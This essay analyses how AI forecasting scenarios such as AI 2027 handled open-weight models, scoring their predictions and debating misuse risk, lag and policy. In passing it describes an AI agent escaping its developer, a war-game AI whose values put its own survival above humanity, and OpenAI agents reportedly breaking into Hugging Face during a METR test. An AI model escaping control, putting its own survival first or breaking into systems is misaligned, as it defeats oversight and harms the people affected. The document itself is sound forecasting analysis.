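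In "Big AI", Chinese companies lose momentum in late 2025 because they lack chips. In reality, they had already taken the lead in open models by then. This error matters for the rest of the scenario because American companies can dominate the world only if nobody else offers a good alternative.

In both endings, open-weight models have produced fake videos of the President, and in early 2027 the United States restricts the largest open ones. In "The agent economy" the restriction covers only the open release of such models, and Europe responds by requiring publicly funded models to have open weights. A European company builds a competitive model on a new European computing cluster. One American company leaves Europe in protest, but its customers can switch to European or community models that are only slightly worse.

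In "Silicon blackmail", the American order also forbids cloud companies to host the training of large open models. It is written to apply worldwide, and anyone who disobeys risks being cut off from chips. Europe loses most of its open alternatives and distrusts the Chinese ones. When American companies threaten to leave, European businesses have nothing to replace them with, and EU regulators face an economic crisis.

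Openness thus works as bargaining power, a larger role than it had in any single story. The Centre's reasoning is sound, but the availability of Chinese weights makes the second ending less likely, because a European company that distrusts DeepSeek's service can run DeepSeek's model on its own computers.

The American government did consider restrictions in 2026, but because of a strong Chinese model, Kimi K3, rather than faked videos. In "Big AI" the heads of the leading laboratories privately ask the President to limit open weights, whereas in reality Microsoft and Nvidia publicly opposed limits.

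### Two opposite forecasts about China

In "Arms race", the American government starts a secret project with its three leading AI companies in 2026. China finds out, merges its companies into a consortium with the state, and has them stop publishing weights in the second half of that year. *AI 2027* has a similar merger but does not say what happens to open releases. The Centre reasoned that a government treating AI as a weapon would stop giving it away. Its prediction was specific enough to check, and it was wrong, since Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026.

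An earlier part of "Arms race" matched events better. In the story, European developers build on Chinese open models and trail the leaders by about nine months. No measurement confirms the nine-month gap, but a comparison of model architectures by the researcher Sebastian Raschka showed that Mistral Large 3 closely follows the design of DeepSeek-V3.

In "Take-off", several Chinese developers of open models are only a few months behind the three leading American companies by the end of 2025. One of them, UnboundAI, pulls ahead of its Chinese rivals by mid-2026 and still publishes its models, though it becomes more secretive about its data. American companies keep their best models closed. This is close to what happened, except that no single Chinese developer pulled ahead of the others.

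In the later chapters of "Take-off", American officials fear that Chinese models will become the standard everywhere, so FrontierAI publishes a powerful model before the end of 2027. The model uses mainly public methods, to avoid revealing FrontierAI's secrets, and is already five months out of date by the company's internal standards. UnboundAI responds two days later.

By early 2029, UnboundAI divides its models into three sizes, keeping the largest closed and the other two open. Alibaba adopted nearly the same policy for its Qwen4 models in November 2026. In the story, terrorists remove the safeguards from the medium model and use it to design a virus, which they release at an international airport. Intelligence agencies detect the plot early enough to cancel flights, and a few people die.

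The biological attack in Hobbhahn's story also ends at an airport, but the model's weights are stolen, so better security might have prevented it. UnboundAI publishes its weights after weeks of debate because it considers American dominance the greater danger. Governments in Hobbhahn's story do almost nothing after about 1,000 deaths, while those in the Centre's story impose strict controls on laboratories after a handful.

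| Scenario | Claim | Period | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Developers publish some reasoning models, which others fine-tune for industry | To early 2026 | Happened |
| Plateau | A European company almost matches the leaders | End of 2025 | Did not happen |
| Plateau | Firms publish older or smaller models for home computers | Late 2026 | Happened |
| Big AI | Chinese companies lose momentum | To early 2026 | Did not happen |
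| Big AI | The leading American open developer closes its best models | Early 2026 | Happened |
| Big AI | The United States drafts limits on open release | To early 2027 | Cannot yet be judged |
| Arms race | European developers build on Chinese open models | To mid-2026 | Happened |
| Arms race | Chinese companies stop publishing weights | Late 2026 | Did not happen |
| Take-off | Chinese open developers are a few months behind | End of 2025 | Happened |
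| Take-off | The leading Chinese developer keeps publishing | Mid-2026 | Happened |
| Take-off | One Chinese company pulls ahead of the others | Mid-2026 | Did not happen |
| Diplomacy | The United States and China ban the largest open models | Early 2029 | Cannot yet be judged |

### Would the bans have stopped anything?

Three of the Centre's scenarios restrict open models by the amount of computation used to train them. The limit is 10²⁶ operations in "Big AI" and "Decentralised mayhem", and 10²⁷ in "Diplomacy", where an AI agent escapes from its developer and a later model could help terrorists build a biological weapon.

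A limit of this kind has a practical advantage, since a government can check the size of a training run more easily than it can measure danger. But it would have missed the best-known open models. For the largest Llama 3.1 and GLM-5, the lower limit is

- 10²⁶ / (3.8 × 10²⁵) ≈ 2.6 times what Meta used
- 10²⁶ / (6.8 × 10²⁴) ≈ 15 times what Zhipu used

The figure for GLM-5 leaves out its later training by trial and error, but that training would have to be 14 times as large as the rest to reach the limit. Newer models such as the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8-Max may have come closer.

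The Centre's limits work in its stories because open developers there use as much computing power as everyone else to reach the frontier. Real Chinese developers came within months of the frontier with much less. A government that copied these limits in 2027 might therefore leave a dangerous open model legal.

### Did the set do better than the single stories?

Of the ten claims in the Centre's table that can be judged, six came true and four did not. That score is less impressive than it looks, because a set of scenarios can score well by covering both sides of a question. If one scenario has China publishing weights in late 2026 and another has it stopping, one of them has to be right. Someone writing a single story has to choose. Several of the six were also easy to predict in July 2025, six months after R1.

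Combinations of outcomes are harder to predict than single ones. Four yes-or-no questions about 2026 have 16 possible combinations of answers, and five stories can contain at most five of them. The questions are whether the leading American open developer closes its best models, whether Chinese companies keep publishing, whether a European company reaches the frontier, and whether the United States bans large open models. The actual answers were yes, yes, no and no. "Big AI" has the American developer closing its best models but portrays China as weak. "Take-off" has Chinese companies continuing to publish and contradicts none of the other answers, which makes it the best of the five on open models. The Centre gave no probabilities, so readers in 2025 could not have learned from the set that "Take-off" deserved more trust than "Arms race".

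Publication dates also explain part of the difference between the set and the two single stories. Hobbhahn wrote before the LLaMA leak, and *What 2025 looks like* came out before Llama 2 and the first Qwen. Neither writer had seen a Chinese company publish a leading model. *AI 2027* is a fairer comparison, because it came out only three months before the Centre's paper and was also written with knowledge of R1. It was right about the lag but then dropped open models from its plot. The Centre's paper followed them further and foresaw, at least in "Take-off", that Chinese companies would go on publishing them.

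Writing several scenarios probably helped the Centre give open models a larger part. An author who has already described a future dominated by a few American companies needs a different one for the next scenario, and widely available models are an obvious choice. This improves a set's range more than its accuracy, but the Centre's readers needed range. A European ministry that had planned for "Big AI" in 2025 would have asked what to do if the main American supplier of open models stopped publishing its best work, a question Meta raised in April 2026.

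## Does leaving open models out weaken the AI 2027 story?

Andrew Dickson argued in a 2025 essay that leaving open models out weakens the story, and he called the omission "untenable" in the title. He objected that *AI 2027* and similar scenarios treat open models as a trivial detail without explaining why they would stop mattering, though he didn't ask for them to be the main storyline. He wrongly claimed that *AI 2027* never mentions an open model, but his argument doesn't depend on that mistake. Dickson doesn't oppose open models, and he says he doesn't support regulating them today.

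The argument has three steps:

1. Harm from open models is harder to contain than harm from closed ones, even when the open models lag.
2. Many more kinds of people and governments can get open models, including some that want to do harm.
3. If the leading companies slow down, open models have more time to catch up and spread dangerous abilities before anyone has a superintelligent system to protect the public.

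Kokotajlo replied in the comments under the essay.

### Who would misuse an open model?

Dickson explained the first step more fully in February 2026, in *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*. A closed developer can block dangerous requests and close the accounts of people who abuse its service, but someone who runs a downloaded model is free of these controls. Kokotajlo did not dispute this, but he questioned how many people would use that freedom to kill on a large scale.

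He wrote that the open models of 2025 to 2027 would not be good enough to create a "super virus" on their own. They could give people some help, but few groups want such a weapon. He said he would worry much more if there were evidence of about ten groups that want one and lack only the technical knowledge a language model could supply. But if some groups in recent decades had both the motive and the expertise and still did not attack, something other than lack of knowledge must have stopped them.

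A count of terrorist groups leaves out the states Dickson also had in mind. North Korea, Iran and Russia may never train a frontier model, but they have armies, skilled hackers and computing power. Kokotajlo answered another of Dickson's examples, the assassination of politicians by drone. He argued that open language models make little difference there, because a human pilot can steer the drone and an autonomous one would carry only a tiny model for recognising images. That is a good reply for drones but not for hacking, where language models help directly.

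The story depends heavily on the number of dangerous groups. In *AI 2027*, Agent-1 could offer "substantial help to terrorists designing bioweapons" in late 2025, but OpenBrain trains it to refuse. An open model matches the earlier Agent-0 within months. If another open model matched Agent-1 after a similar delay, anyone could remove the refusals and get that help by about the end of 2026. The scenario would then avoid disaster mainly because hardly anybody tries to cause one, an assumption it never states.

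Scott Alexander, one of AI 2027's authors, offered some support for this assumption in August 2026. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, he notes that the non-state attacks in Wikipedia's list of bioterrorism killed a median of zero people. However, a median doesn't reflect the rare, very deadly attack that worries Dickson. Past attackers may also have failed because they lacked skills that a better model could provide.

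### Dickson's test case

Dickson tested Kokotajlo's position by applying it to an event from the slowdown ending. In February 2028 OpenBrain asks its new model, Safer-3, to name the most dangerous thing it could do. In AI Futures Project's account, Safer-3 offers plans for mirror life, which would probably destroy the biosphere. Mirror life means hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules, and other living things might have no defence against them. If open models lag by a year, as Dickson assumed, anyone could download a model with the same ability by February 2029.

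Dickson raised the same problem about loss of control. *AI 2027* treats a rogue AI with the abilities of 2027 as terrifying in 2027. A year later, people could run equally capable open models with no safeguards, or deliberately let them act on their own. He asked why this would not deserve a mention.

Kokotajlo replied that a year is already a long time in AI. During an intelligence explosion, when AI systems speed up their own improvement by doing AI research, he said a year "is so long that it means irrelevance". He guessed that some minor laboratory might release an open equivalent of the February 2027 model in 2028, though he thought this was far from guaranteed. By then, he expected, superintelligent systems would be at work throughout the economy and the armed forces, and would probably detect a terrorist group before it finished a weapon. If mirror life escaped anyway, he thought they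 would be able to stop it, or at least keep people alive while the biosphere collapsed.

Kokotajlo said twice that he was not confident of this. He said the team had thought about the question only "a little bit" and had very limited space. He thought that in the race ending the AIs would realistically strike first at any terrorist group or company that posed a real threat, but that few would pose one, so it hadn't seemed worth including. He invited Dickson to write a three-page alternative.

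Dickson asked for a survey or a paper to support the claim that open models are irrelevant. Kokotajlo referred him to the scenario's research page, where the AI Futures Project estimates that AI would take about a year to get from superhuman programming to superintelligence. He added that he would not trust a survey, because hardly anyone had thought seriously about how fast such a takeoff would be.

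Alexander had made a similar argument in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* (2025). He estimated that the leading companies were a year or two ahead of the best open models and expected the intelligence explosion to last a year or two. When the leaders passed human level, open models would therefore be only somewhat better than the best models of any kind in 2025, too weak to be an effective check on superintelligence.

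Kokotajlo's claim about the lag is a good argument about power, because a contest depends on how far one side is ahead. Dickson is worried about harm, which depends more on what a model can do than on its rank. A model that can guide an amateur through building a weapon can still do so after better models appear. A better frontier model reduces that danger only if somebody uses it for defence, so Kokotajlo also needs his claim about superintelligent defenders.

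### Lag multiplied by speed

The disagreement about irrelevance comes down to a multiplication. If AI advances faster than usual, a lag of some months covers more progress than usual:

gap in months of ordinary progress = lag in months × speed

In June 2027 of the story, OpenBrain improves its algorithms ten times as fast as it could without AI. Only about half of ordinary progress comes from algorithms. The other half comes from computing power, which still grows at its normal rate. The overall speed is therefore

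(10 + 1) / 2 = 5.5

which *AI 2027* gives as about 5. At that speed:

- a lag of four months is worth 4 × 5 = 20 months of ordinary progress
- a lag of twelve months is worth 12 × 5 = 60 months, or five years

At the normal pace of AI development, an open model that lags by four months is four months of progress behind. A five-year gap would make it look primitive, since five years is roughly the time between GPT-3 and GPT-5.

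These figures are too high for June 2027 itself, because OpenBrain has only just reached that speed. A fairer estimate adds up the speeds of the months in between. The story puts the algorithmic multiplier at 4 in March and 10 in June. If it rises evenly, the overall speeds from March to June are 2.5, 3.5, 4.5 and 5.5, which add up to 16 months. For the full year before the end of June, a multiplier of 2 in late 2026 and 3 in January and February 2027 gives

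(6 × 1.5) + (2 × 2) + 16 = 29 months

That is less than half of the five years, but the gap then grows quickly. The multiplier reaches 25 in August and 50 in September, and by the same method, a four-month lag is worth about 53 months by the end of September. Kokotajlo's claim of irrelevance is therefore weak for the first half of 2027 and much stronger for the autumn.

AI Futures Project's *Takeoff Forecast* puts the multiplier at 250 in November and 2,000 in December, but a rising multiplier can't keep widening the leader's lead in ability. *AI 2027* itself warns of this, giving the example of research that would run into diminishing returns after five to ten years at ordinary speed, but after 18 to 37 days at a hundred times that speed. The leader would then stop pulling away, and slower developers could approach the same limit.

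The formula also assumes that the lag stays the same, which is doubtful when only the leader has automated researchers. If OpenBrain advanced at five times the ordinary speed and open developers at the ordinary speed, the gap would grow by four months of progress every month. Alexander expects companies to release few new models during an intelligence explosion, so open developers would also have fewer new models to distill. But they could use their own models for research, and some breakthroughs are easy to copy. A reader commenting on Dickson's essay pointed out that reasoning had turned out to be easy to copy, since a $4,500 fine-tuning run had made a very small model competitive with frontier models in mathematics.

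### When would the defenders arrive?

If an open model matched the February 2027 model in 2028, the lag would be 11 to 22 months. Epoch AI's average lag for early 2026 was four months. The table shows when open models would match three of the story's models under a short lag and under Dickson's lag.

| Closed model | Date in the story | Open equivalent after 4 months | Open equivalent after 12 months |
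|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-2 | February 2027 | June 2027 | February 2028 |
| Agent-3-mini | July 2027 | November 2027 | July 2028 |
| Safer-3 (slowdown ending only) | February 2028 | June 2028 | February 2029 |

Superintelligence arrives in December 2027 in the race ending and in April 2028 in the slowdown ending, so Safer-3's abilities would become public only after superintelligence existed, even with the short lag. Dickson could have chosen Agent-3-mini, which is a harder case for Kokotajlo. The American government in the story believes that terrorists with its weights might destroy civilisation. With a lag of a year, an open equivalent would still come after superintelligence in both endings. With a lag of four months, it would come one month before superintelligence in the race ending and five months before in the slowdown ending, when the defenders Kokotajlo relies on would not exist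 yet.

The dates in the table would be later if open developers failed to keep up with the accelerating frontier, and the plot contains a reason they might. In November 2027 of the slowdown ending, the President effectively shuts down the advanced AI projects of the five leading American companies behind OpenBrain and has most of their computing power sold to OpenBrain. China has already gathered its best researchers around DeepCent. This would leave few developers able to publish a model near the frontier. *AI 2027* could have used these events to explain in a sentence what became of open models, which is the kind of account Dickson asked for.

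Dickson also doubts that superintelligent defenders would be as easy to use as Kokotajlo suggests. His February 2026 essay argues that they would have to monitor users of open models worldwide and use force against some of them, starting by about 2028. He thinks international relations make it unrealistic for any country to do this alone, even if it had the technology. The story shows the American government wiretapping OpenBrain's employees, but it never shows a worldwide search for people running open models. Dickson is right that the story should include such a system if its plot depends on one. It should also include the first strikes that Kokotajlo thought realistic, since armed attacks on companies would be major events in any history of 2028.

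The idea that fast progress helps defenders has some independent support. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that a world able to cure cancer and ageing by January 2029 should have wearable devices by mid-2030 that protect people from almost any infection. But he noted that his biological arguments did not cover mirror life, the danger in Dickson's example.

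### How slow is the slowdown?

Dickson's third step fits a genuine slowdown better than the one in *AI 2027*, which delays superintelligence by only four months. The safer model that replaces Agent-4 still speeds up algorithmic research twentyfold, which makes overall progress about (20 + 1) / 2 = 10.5 times as fast as usual. Open developers working at an ordinary pace would keep falling further behind.

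Slowing below the usual pace would have the opposite effect. If the leading companies advanced at half the usual speed, a four-month lag would amount to two months of normal progress. If they stopped and open developers carried on as before, the open models would catch up in about four months. A government that wanted a pause of several years would therefore have to decide what to do about open models, and the slowdown ending gives no example of this.

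### What 2026 adds

AI progress in 2026 has been much closer to its ordinary speed than to the speeds AI 2027 describes for summer 2027. In September, Anthropic reported that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration. This was the company's own assessment, but if it is right, an open model four months behind the leading models trails them by less than eight months of ordinary progress and is still fairly modern.

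The finding doesn't refute *AI 2027*, because the scenario has not reached its intelligence explosion either. By the formula above, its overall speed is only 1.25 in early 2026 and about 1.5 at the end of the year. The test comes later, and AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) delays it further. It puts the full automation of programming about three to five years later than the group's earlier model did, largely because it predicts smaller gains in research speed before that point. On that forecast, a lag of a few months remains a small gap for open models for several more years.

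Other critics doubt that the largest speed-ups are possible. *When Decades Become Days* describes what a 2,500-fold speed-up might require: choosing experiments ten times better, learning five times as much from each, avoiding the mistakes that waste half of all experiments, and using a twenty-fifth of the computing power for each. It says any one of these would be a remarkable achievement. *AI 2027* also acknowledges that the advances it places in 2027 could plausibly take up to five times as long. If they took that long, a one-year lag would be about a fifth of the takeoff, and open models could take part in most of it.

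There is less evidence about misuse, but it shows that an old model can still be useful to someone with bad intentions. The Russian propaganda network CopyCop used Llama 3 models that were about 17 months old when this was revealed in September 2025. The network accepted lower quality in exchange for control over its model. For hacking, the UK AI Security Institute found open models four to seven months behind the frontier, and Alexander reports that the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. However, the best-known AI attack of 2026 came from OpenAI's own agents, which according to METR broke into Hugging Face during a test, and not from criminals using an open model. This supports *AI 2027*'s attention to the leading laboratories.

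Biology offers a close parallel to Dickson's test case. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* describes how Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, would significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons capable of mass harm. Eleven months later, the open-weight Kimi K2.6 overtook GPT-5, a newer model than Opus 4, on Epoch's general index. That index doesn't measure help with weapons, so this doesn't prove that the same danger became public. In August 2026, Alexander was still writing about AI-assisted bioterrorism as something that might happen. The lack of a known attack fits Kokotajlo's belief that few groups want to carry one out, but it is also what we would expect if the models were not yet good enough.

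Alexander is calm mainly because he thinks society would get a warning. He expects AI to make attacks twice as deadly before it makes them a thousand times as deadly, and governments to ban open models after the first small disaster. He admits that attacks are so rare, and progress so fast, that nobody may attempt one in between. Faster progress makes this more likely, since a step that would take five years at the ordinary pace would take one year at five times the pace. So the fast progress that supports Kokotajlo's argument that lagging models become irrelevant also weakens Alexander's argument that small disasters will come first.

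### Facts and speed

Intelligence agencies are better placed than forecasters to determine how many groups want to cause mass deaths and lack only the knowledge. Dickson assumed that open models lag by a year, and Alexander assumed a year or two, but most measurements for 2026 are between four and seven months. Alexander's own estimate in August 2026 was about six months. The shorter lag helps Dickson's argument because it means dangerous open models arrive before the story has superintelligent defenders.

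Whether a lag of that length makes a model irrelevant depends on how fast AI progresses. Two people could agree on every measurement from 2026 and still disagree about this because they expect different rates of progress in the years ahead. How powerful the defenders would be also depends mostly on the speed of progress. Whether they have the right to watch every user of an open model is a political question that neither faster progress nor better data would settle.

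Leaving out open models does little to weaken *AI 2027* from autumn 2027 onwards, provided that progress is as fast as *AI 2027* assumes, but it weakens the account of the months before. A reader commenting on Dickson's essay thought that a virus designed with open-source AI would not end civilisation, but would change the course of AI if people knew where it came from. In the story, a leaked memo about Agent-4 is enough to put government officials on a joint oversight committee with OpenBrain's leaders in October 2027. A serious attack using an open model that summer could have led to government oversight, perhaps of the whole industry, before OpenBrain had built Agent-4.

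## Why was openness so often a background detail?

When Andrew Dickson asked Kokotajlo why open models play such a small part in *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo said that he had very little space and that a model a year behind would be irrelevant during an intelligence explosion. This is his own account, given after publication, and any other reason is an inference from the texts and from how the authors worked. Four explanations seem plausible, and each implies a prediction that readers can check against the record.

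| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Date of writing | Authors mention open models more as those models improve |
| Theory of progress | Everyone behind the leader fades from the story once AI speeds up its own development |
| Form of the story | Authors of a single story leave out open models even if they think such models could matter |
| Position of the authors | People from closed laboratories, or from exercises without an open developer, mention open models less |

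Lack of space explains little by itself. The main text of *AI 2027* has roughly 14,800 words and includes a detailed account of how spies copy a model from 25 servers. A twenty-word sentence on what became of open models would have added about 0.14% to its length. Limited space is a good reason to omit a subplot, but the lack of even one sentence suggests that the writers thought the subject unimportant or did not think of it.

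### Counting the mentions

A word count gives a rough measure of how much attention the two vignettes pay to openness. The count below includes every "open source" and "open weights", in the singular or plural and with or without a hyphen, and separately every form of "fine-tune". It includes the expandable boxes in *AI 2027* but leaves out footnotes, reader comments and the two endings. The word totals are estimates, and the rate is

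mentions per 10,000 words = mentions / total words × 10,000

| Text | Words | Open source or open weights | Rate | Fine-tuning | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *What 2026 looks like* | 4,900 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 18.4 |
| *AI 2027* | 14,800 | 1 | 0.7 | 3 | 2.0 |

The difference between no mention and one is too small to show a change. At the rate in *AI 2027*, a 4,900-word text would contain a third of a mention on average, so most texts of that length would contain none. Including the slowdown ending would add the remark about activists and open source, but also several thousand words.

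*AI 2027* took far more work than Kokotajlo's 2021 story but did not give openness much more attention, so haste is a poor explanation for its limited coverage. In Sun's interview *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)* (2025), Kokotajlo estimated that the 2021 story took him about two months at half-time, or one month of full-time work. *AI 2027* took something like five people working full-time for more than half a year, or at least thirty person-months.

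Mentions of fine-tuning fell to about a ninth of their earlier rate, partly because by 2025 many researchers called everything after the initial training "post-training", a term *AI 2027* uses several times. The people described as fine-tuning models also changed. Three of the nine mentions in *What 2026 looks like* concern efforts to influence an audience, by propagandists, publishers and the Christian Coalition. In *AI 2027*, one mention concerns OpenBrain's customers, one an outside evaluator, and one a technical detail of training.

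The count leaves out DeepCent, the most important outsider to adapt a model in *AI 2027*. After China steals Agent-2, DeepCent has "post-trained" the weights by August 2027. *AI 2027* therefore did consider what a competitor could do with a leading model's weights, but the competitor was a state-backed company that got them by theft.

The count covers only the two vignettes. Open source is more prominent in *Situational Awareness*, where Aschenbrenner discusses it in at least four chapters. He was arguing for a forecast, so he had to answer the obvious objection in June 2024 that open models had almost caught up. Someone writing a story can move on to the next event without answering such objections.

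### Were the stories written too early?

The date of writing is a good explanation for why openness was a background detail in *What 2026 looks like*. Downloadable language models were so weak in August 2021 that Kokotajlo would have needed unusual foresight to write a scene about them. The next two stories also fit this explanation. Four months after Stable Diffusion came out, Marius Hobbhahn wrote about a YouTuber adapting a public model, and *What 2025 looks like* mentioned LLaMA within weeks of the leak.

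By May 2023, professional forecasters were also considering openness. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, reported on a two-day workshop where forecasters and experts compared policies for reducing AI risk. They were most optimistic about export controls on models and limits on what people may do through a developer's programming interface. They noted that such export controls might hamper open-source efforts to build and spread powerful AI. Interface limits don't affect models that people run themselves, so both policies directly raised the question of openness.

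Publication date does not explain why *AI 2027* gave open models so little attention. It came out ten weeks after DeepSeek-R1, when there was far more reason to discuss them than when Aschenbrenner wrote, yet it covers them less than he did. Only three months later, the Centre for Future Generations gave open models a part in each of its five scenarios.

### Does the leader decide everything?

If everyone behind the leader becomes irrelevant, as Kokotajlo told Dickson, an author has no reason to write about them. This theory also explains why the one open model in *AI 2027* appears in early 2026, before research has sped up much.

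But the theory should apply to every follower, and some stay in the story. In July 2027 the other American companies release systems close to what OpenBrain had in January. They realise they can't compete, so they push for immediate regulation to slow OpenBrain down. A month later the White House considers seizing their data centres, which would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's computing power from 20% to 50%. DeepCent gets whole scenes, although its research moves at less than half OpenBrain's speed.

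These followers matter because they have computing power or political influence. An open developer could have both, and the authors don't explain why it would not. They may have assumed that a model running on many small computers matters little compared with one in a giant data centre. In one of the AI Futures Project's games, the public had access to frontier models for part of the time, but the five largest groups of AI systems still controlled about 90% of the world's computing power, and the public's systems had little effect on the result. This is weak support for the theory, because the organisers chose how to divide the computing power.

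The theory therefore explains why hobbyists are absent from the second half of 2027. It is less convincing for a company like DeepSeek, which publishes its weights and also runs its own data centres. The story includes such a company, DeepCent, but omits the practice of publishing weights.

### What a single story leaves out

Writing one period at a time can remove a development that the author thinks is likely. Suppose a writer divides the future into four periods and believes that in each there is a 30% chance of an open release that changes the course of events. In every period the better guess is that no such release happens, so the writer leaves it out four times. If the periods are independent, the chance of at least one such release is

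1 − 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.76

The most likely single story then contains no important open release, although about three quarters of possible futures contain at least one. The 30% chance per period is invented, but the same thing happens with any event that is unlikely in each period and likely over the whole timeline.

Kokotajlo's account of the method fits this. He told Sun that the team asked people in Washington about the 2028 presidential election, found that nobody knew, and "just picked the best guess", which was JD Vance. He recalled that in an earlier draft, SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, became law. When the bill failed, the team wrote a future with practically no meaningful regulation. He had worked in much the same way in 2021, and admitted in *What 2026 looks like* that he sometimes kept an implausible event because he couldn't think of anything better and had to move on.

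The method also favours things that grow steadily. For 2025 and 2026, Kokotajlo and his co-authors relied heavily on extending trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. The lag between open and closed models can be extrapolated in the same way, and they predicted it well. A board's decision to publish or withhold a model is harder to predict from trends.

*Musings on scenario forecasting and AI*, from March 2025, lists "AI Access" among the factors that shape the future. It explains that people can gain access through a company's service or through the weights, and notes that governments might ban open release. It then sketches four short scenarios: a model leaks, China steals a model, a Chinese company matches the American frontier within three months, and countries sign a treaty. Nobody publishes weights in any of them. The scenarios aren't a forecast, since the author calls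 them illustrations, but they are a small example of how easily a writer can list openness as a factor and then choose more dramatic ways for a model to get out.

Leaks and thefts are easy to narrate because they have a culprit, a victim and a date. The effects of open release are harder because they come from thousands of people who each do something small. A writer can still show them by following one person, as Hobbhahn did with his YouTuber. Kokotajlo remembered that many people at the 2021 vignettes workshop wrote about a day in somebody's life, while he and others wrote dated timelines. A timeline of a race naturally follows the companies and governments in front. So the choice of viewpoint may matter more than the number of characters, though this inference rests on only a few stories.

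Research on judgement suggests that reviewers would not reliably notice such a gap. In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start and asked how often each would be the cause. People who saw the full diagram assigned about 8% of failures to "all other problems". A second group saw a version without three of the main branches. The first group had assigned 39% of failures to those branches, so the second group should have assigned about 47% to "all other problems", but they assigned only 14%. Experienced mechanics also underestimated what was missing.

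People commenting on a draft scenario could easily make the same mistake, though a scenario is much more complex than a diagram of car faults. More than a hundred people commented on *AI 2027* before publication. They could object to any sentence in the draft, but they would notice a missing subject only if they thought of it themselves.

*We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff* describes how forecasters can also predict narrow measures well but pay too little attention to how the predicted development changes the world. This closely fits the treatment of the open model in *AI 2027*. The authors expected the model to match Agent-0, and it roughly did, but they did not ask who would build on it or how a government would react.

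One remedy is to write several stories. Convergence Analysis' *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* argues that neither expertise in AI nor forecasting gives reliable predictions, so people who work on AI governance should also test their strategies against different futures. Sets of scenarios, such as the Centre for Future Generations' five stories, gave more space to open models. Kokotajlo wants more stories too, but he told Sun that his team's contest for alternative scenarios had drawn only about 15 entries, most of them poor.

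### Former employers and empty seats

Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner both worked at OpenAI, so it would be natural for them to see the future from inside a closed laboratory. The introduction to *AI 2027* lists "experience at OpenAI" among the things that informed the scenario. One of the scenario's ideas, that companies falling behind would start calling for regulation, came from an unpublished scenario Kokotajlo wrote while he worked at OpenAI.

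The record doesn't support the wider claim that working at OpenAI made authors ignore open models. Kokotajlo was at the Center on Long-Term Risk when he wrote the story that doesn't mention them. Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, discussed them at length. Kokotajlo's four co-authors came from forecasting, safety research, policy work, university and blogging. A small effect of working at OpenAI could easily be missed, though, because there are so few authors and Kokotajlo wrote or co-wrote two of the texts.

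The team's war games could introduce subjects that the writers had missed, but open release was less likely to come up if no player had a reason to publish a model's weights. Kokotajlo told Sun that when the team reached the most extreme parts of 2027, they stopped writing, played war games and took inspiration from the results, without copying any game directly. In one game, the players had advanced AI build a reliable lie detector. Governments could then check whether the other side was keeping to a treaty, and the President used it to test his staff's loyalty, which led to a coup and a countercoup. Kokotajlo said that nobody had been thinking about this before.

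In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes a game of this kind with about a dozen people. One played the President, another his chief of staff, and a third the entire AI safety community. Adler played the AI and rolled dice to determine its values, which put its own survival above the good of humanity. Each thirty-minute round covered a few months, and AI improved at the speed given in *AI 2027* whatever the players did. The organisers chose characters with influence over AI development.

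Other games have had players for China, Europe and the leading laboratories. None of these accounts mentions a player for open developers or the people who adapt their models. Adding one would have been easy, since a single player could represent the whole safety community. However, Adler's game took place after *AI 2027* came out, and the roles in the roughly 25 earlier exercises may have been different, so it remains a guess that the lack of such a player influenced the text.

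Two exercises by other organisers suggest that which actors are represented matters less than how the scenario is written. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes the board game Intelligence Rising, in which four teams typically play governments such as China and the United States and companies such as OpenAI or DeepSeek. A team can therefore play DeepSeek, but only as one more competitor in a race, and including it doesn't ensure that anyone considers what happens after it publishes a model.

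No participant in the second exercise played a developer. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, report on sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, where fifteen to twenty senior officials per session played members of a cabinet. In the first round, criminals carried out cyberattacks with FlowGPT, a model whose developer the government had publicly backed and funded. The government could at least put pressure on that developer. In the second round, the organisers removed this leverage by introducing an equally capable open-weight competitor with few safeguards. Preventing the misuse of open weights became one of the main subjects of discussion.

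So open models can change a game even if nobody plays an open developer, because the organisers can write an open model into the events. They did so in 2026, after a year in which Chinese companies had published one strong model after another, and the timing may partly explain their choice.

Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, had also helped to run a workshop with no roles. *Scenario Forecasting Workshop* (Lifland and Griffin, 2024) explains that each participant wrote a story in five stages from the present to superintelligence, then discussed it in a group of three. Participants could write about anyone they liked. The groups discussed how soon they would expect superintelligence if they had seen the story come true up to a given stage, and asked similar questions about humans losing power and about a good future. Nearly all of the 23 who gave feedback thought the workshop was a good use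 of their time, and people generally got more from the writing than from the discussion.

Lifland and Griffin don't mention open models in their account, and a lack of seats can't be the reason. The questions may partly explain it, since they were about the date of superintelligence and the chance of disaster. Participants would have given an open release much weight only if they believed it changed one of these. The version that Romeo Dean, another co-author of *AI 2027*, helped run for a student group dropped these questions and added forecasts for seven benchmarks. Those forecasts also directed attention to what the best systems could do rather than who could get them.

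### Allowing for hindsight

A critic in 2026 knows which omitted subject became important, so the omission looks worse than it was. If a writer leaves out twenty developments that each have a 10% chance of mattering, each omission is reasonable, but about two of the developments will matter anyway, and critics will remember only those.

It is fair to compare the scenarios with what people were writing at the time. By that standard, Kokotajlo's silence on openness in 2021 is easy to excuse. Criticism of *AI 2027* for the same omission depends much less on hindsight. *Musings on scenario forecasting and AI* had listed access to weights as a major factor a month before the scenario came out, and Dickson complained about the omission the year it was published, before most of the Chinese releases that now make it so noticeable. Nobody needed to foresee the exact ranking of Chinese laboratories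 to ask what would happen after an open model matched Agent-0.

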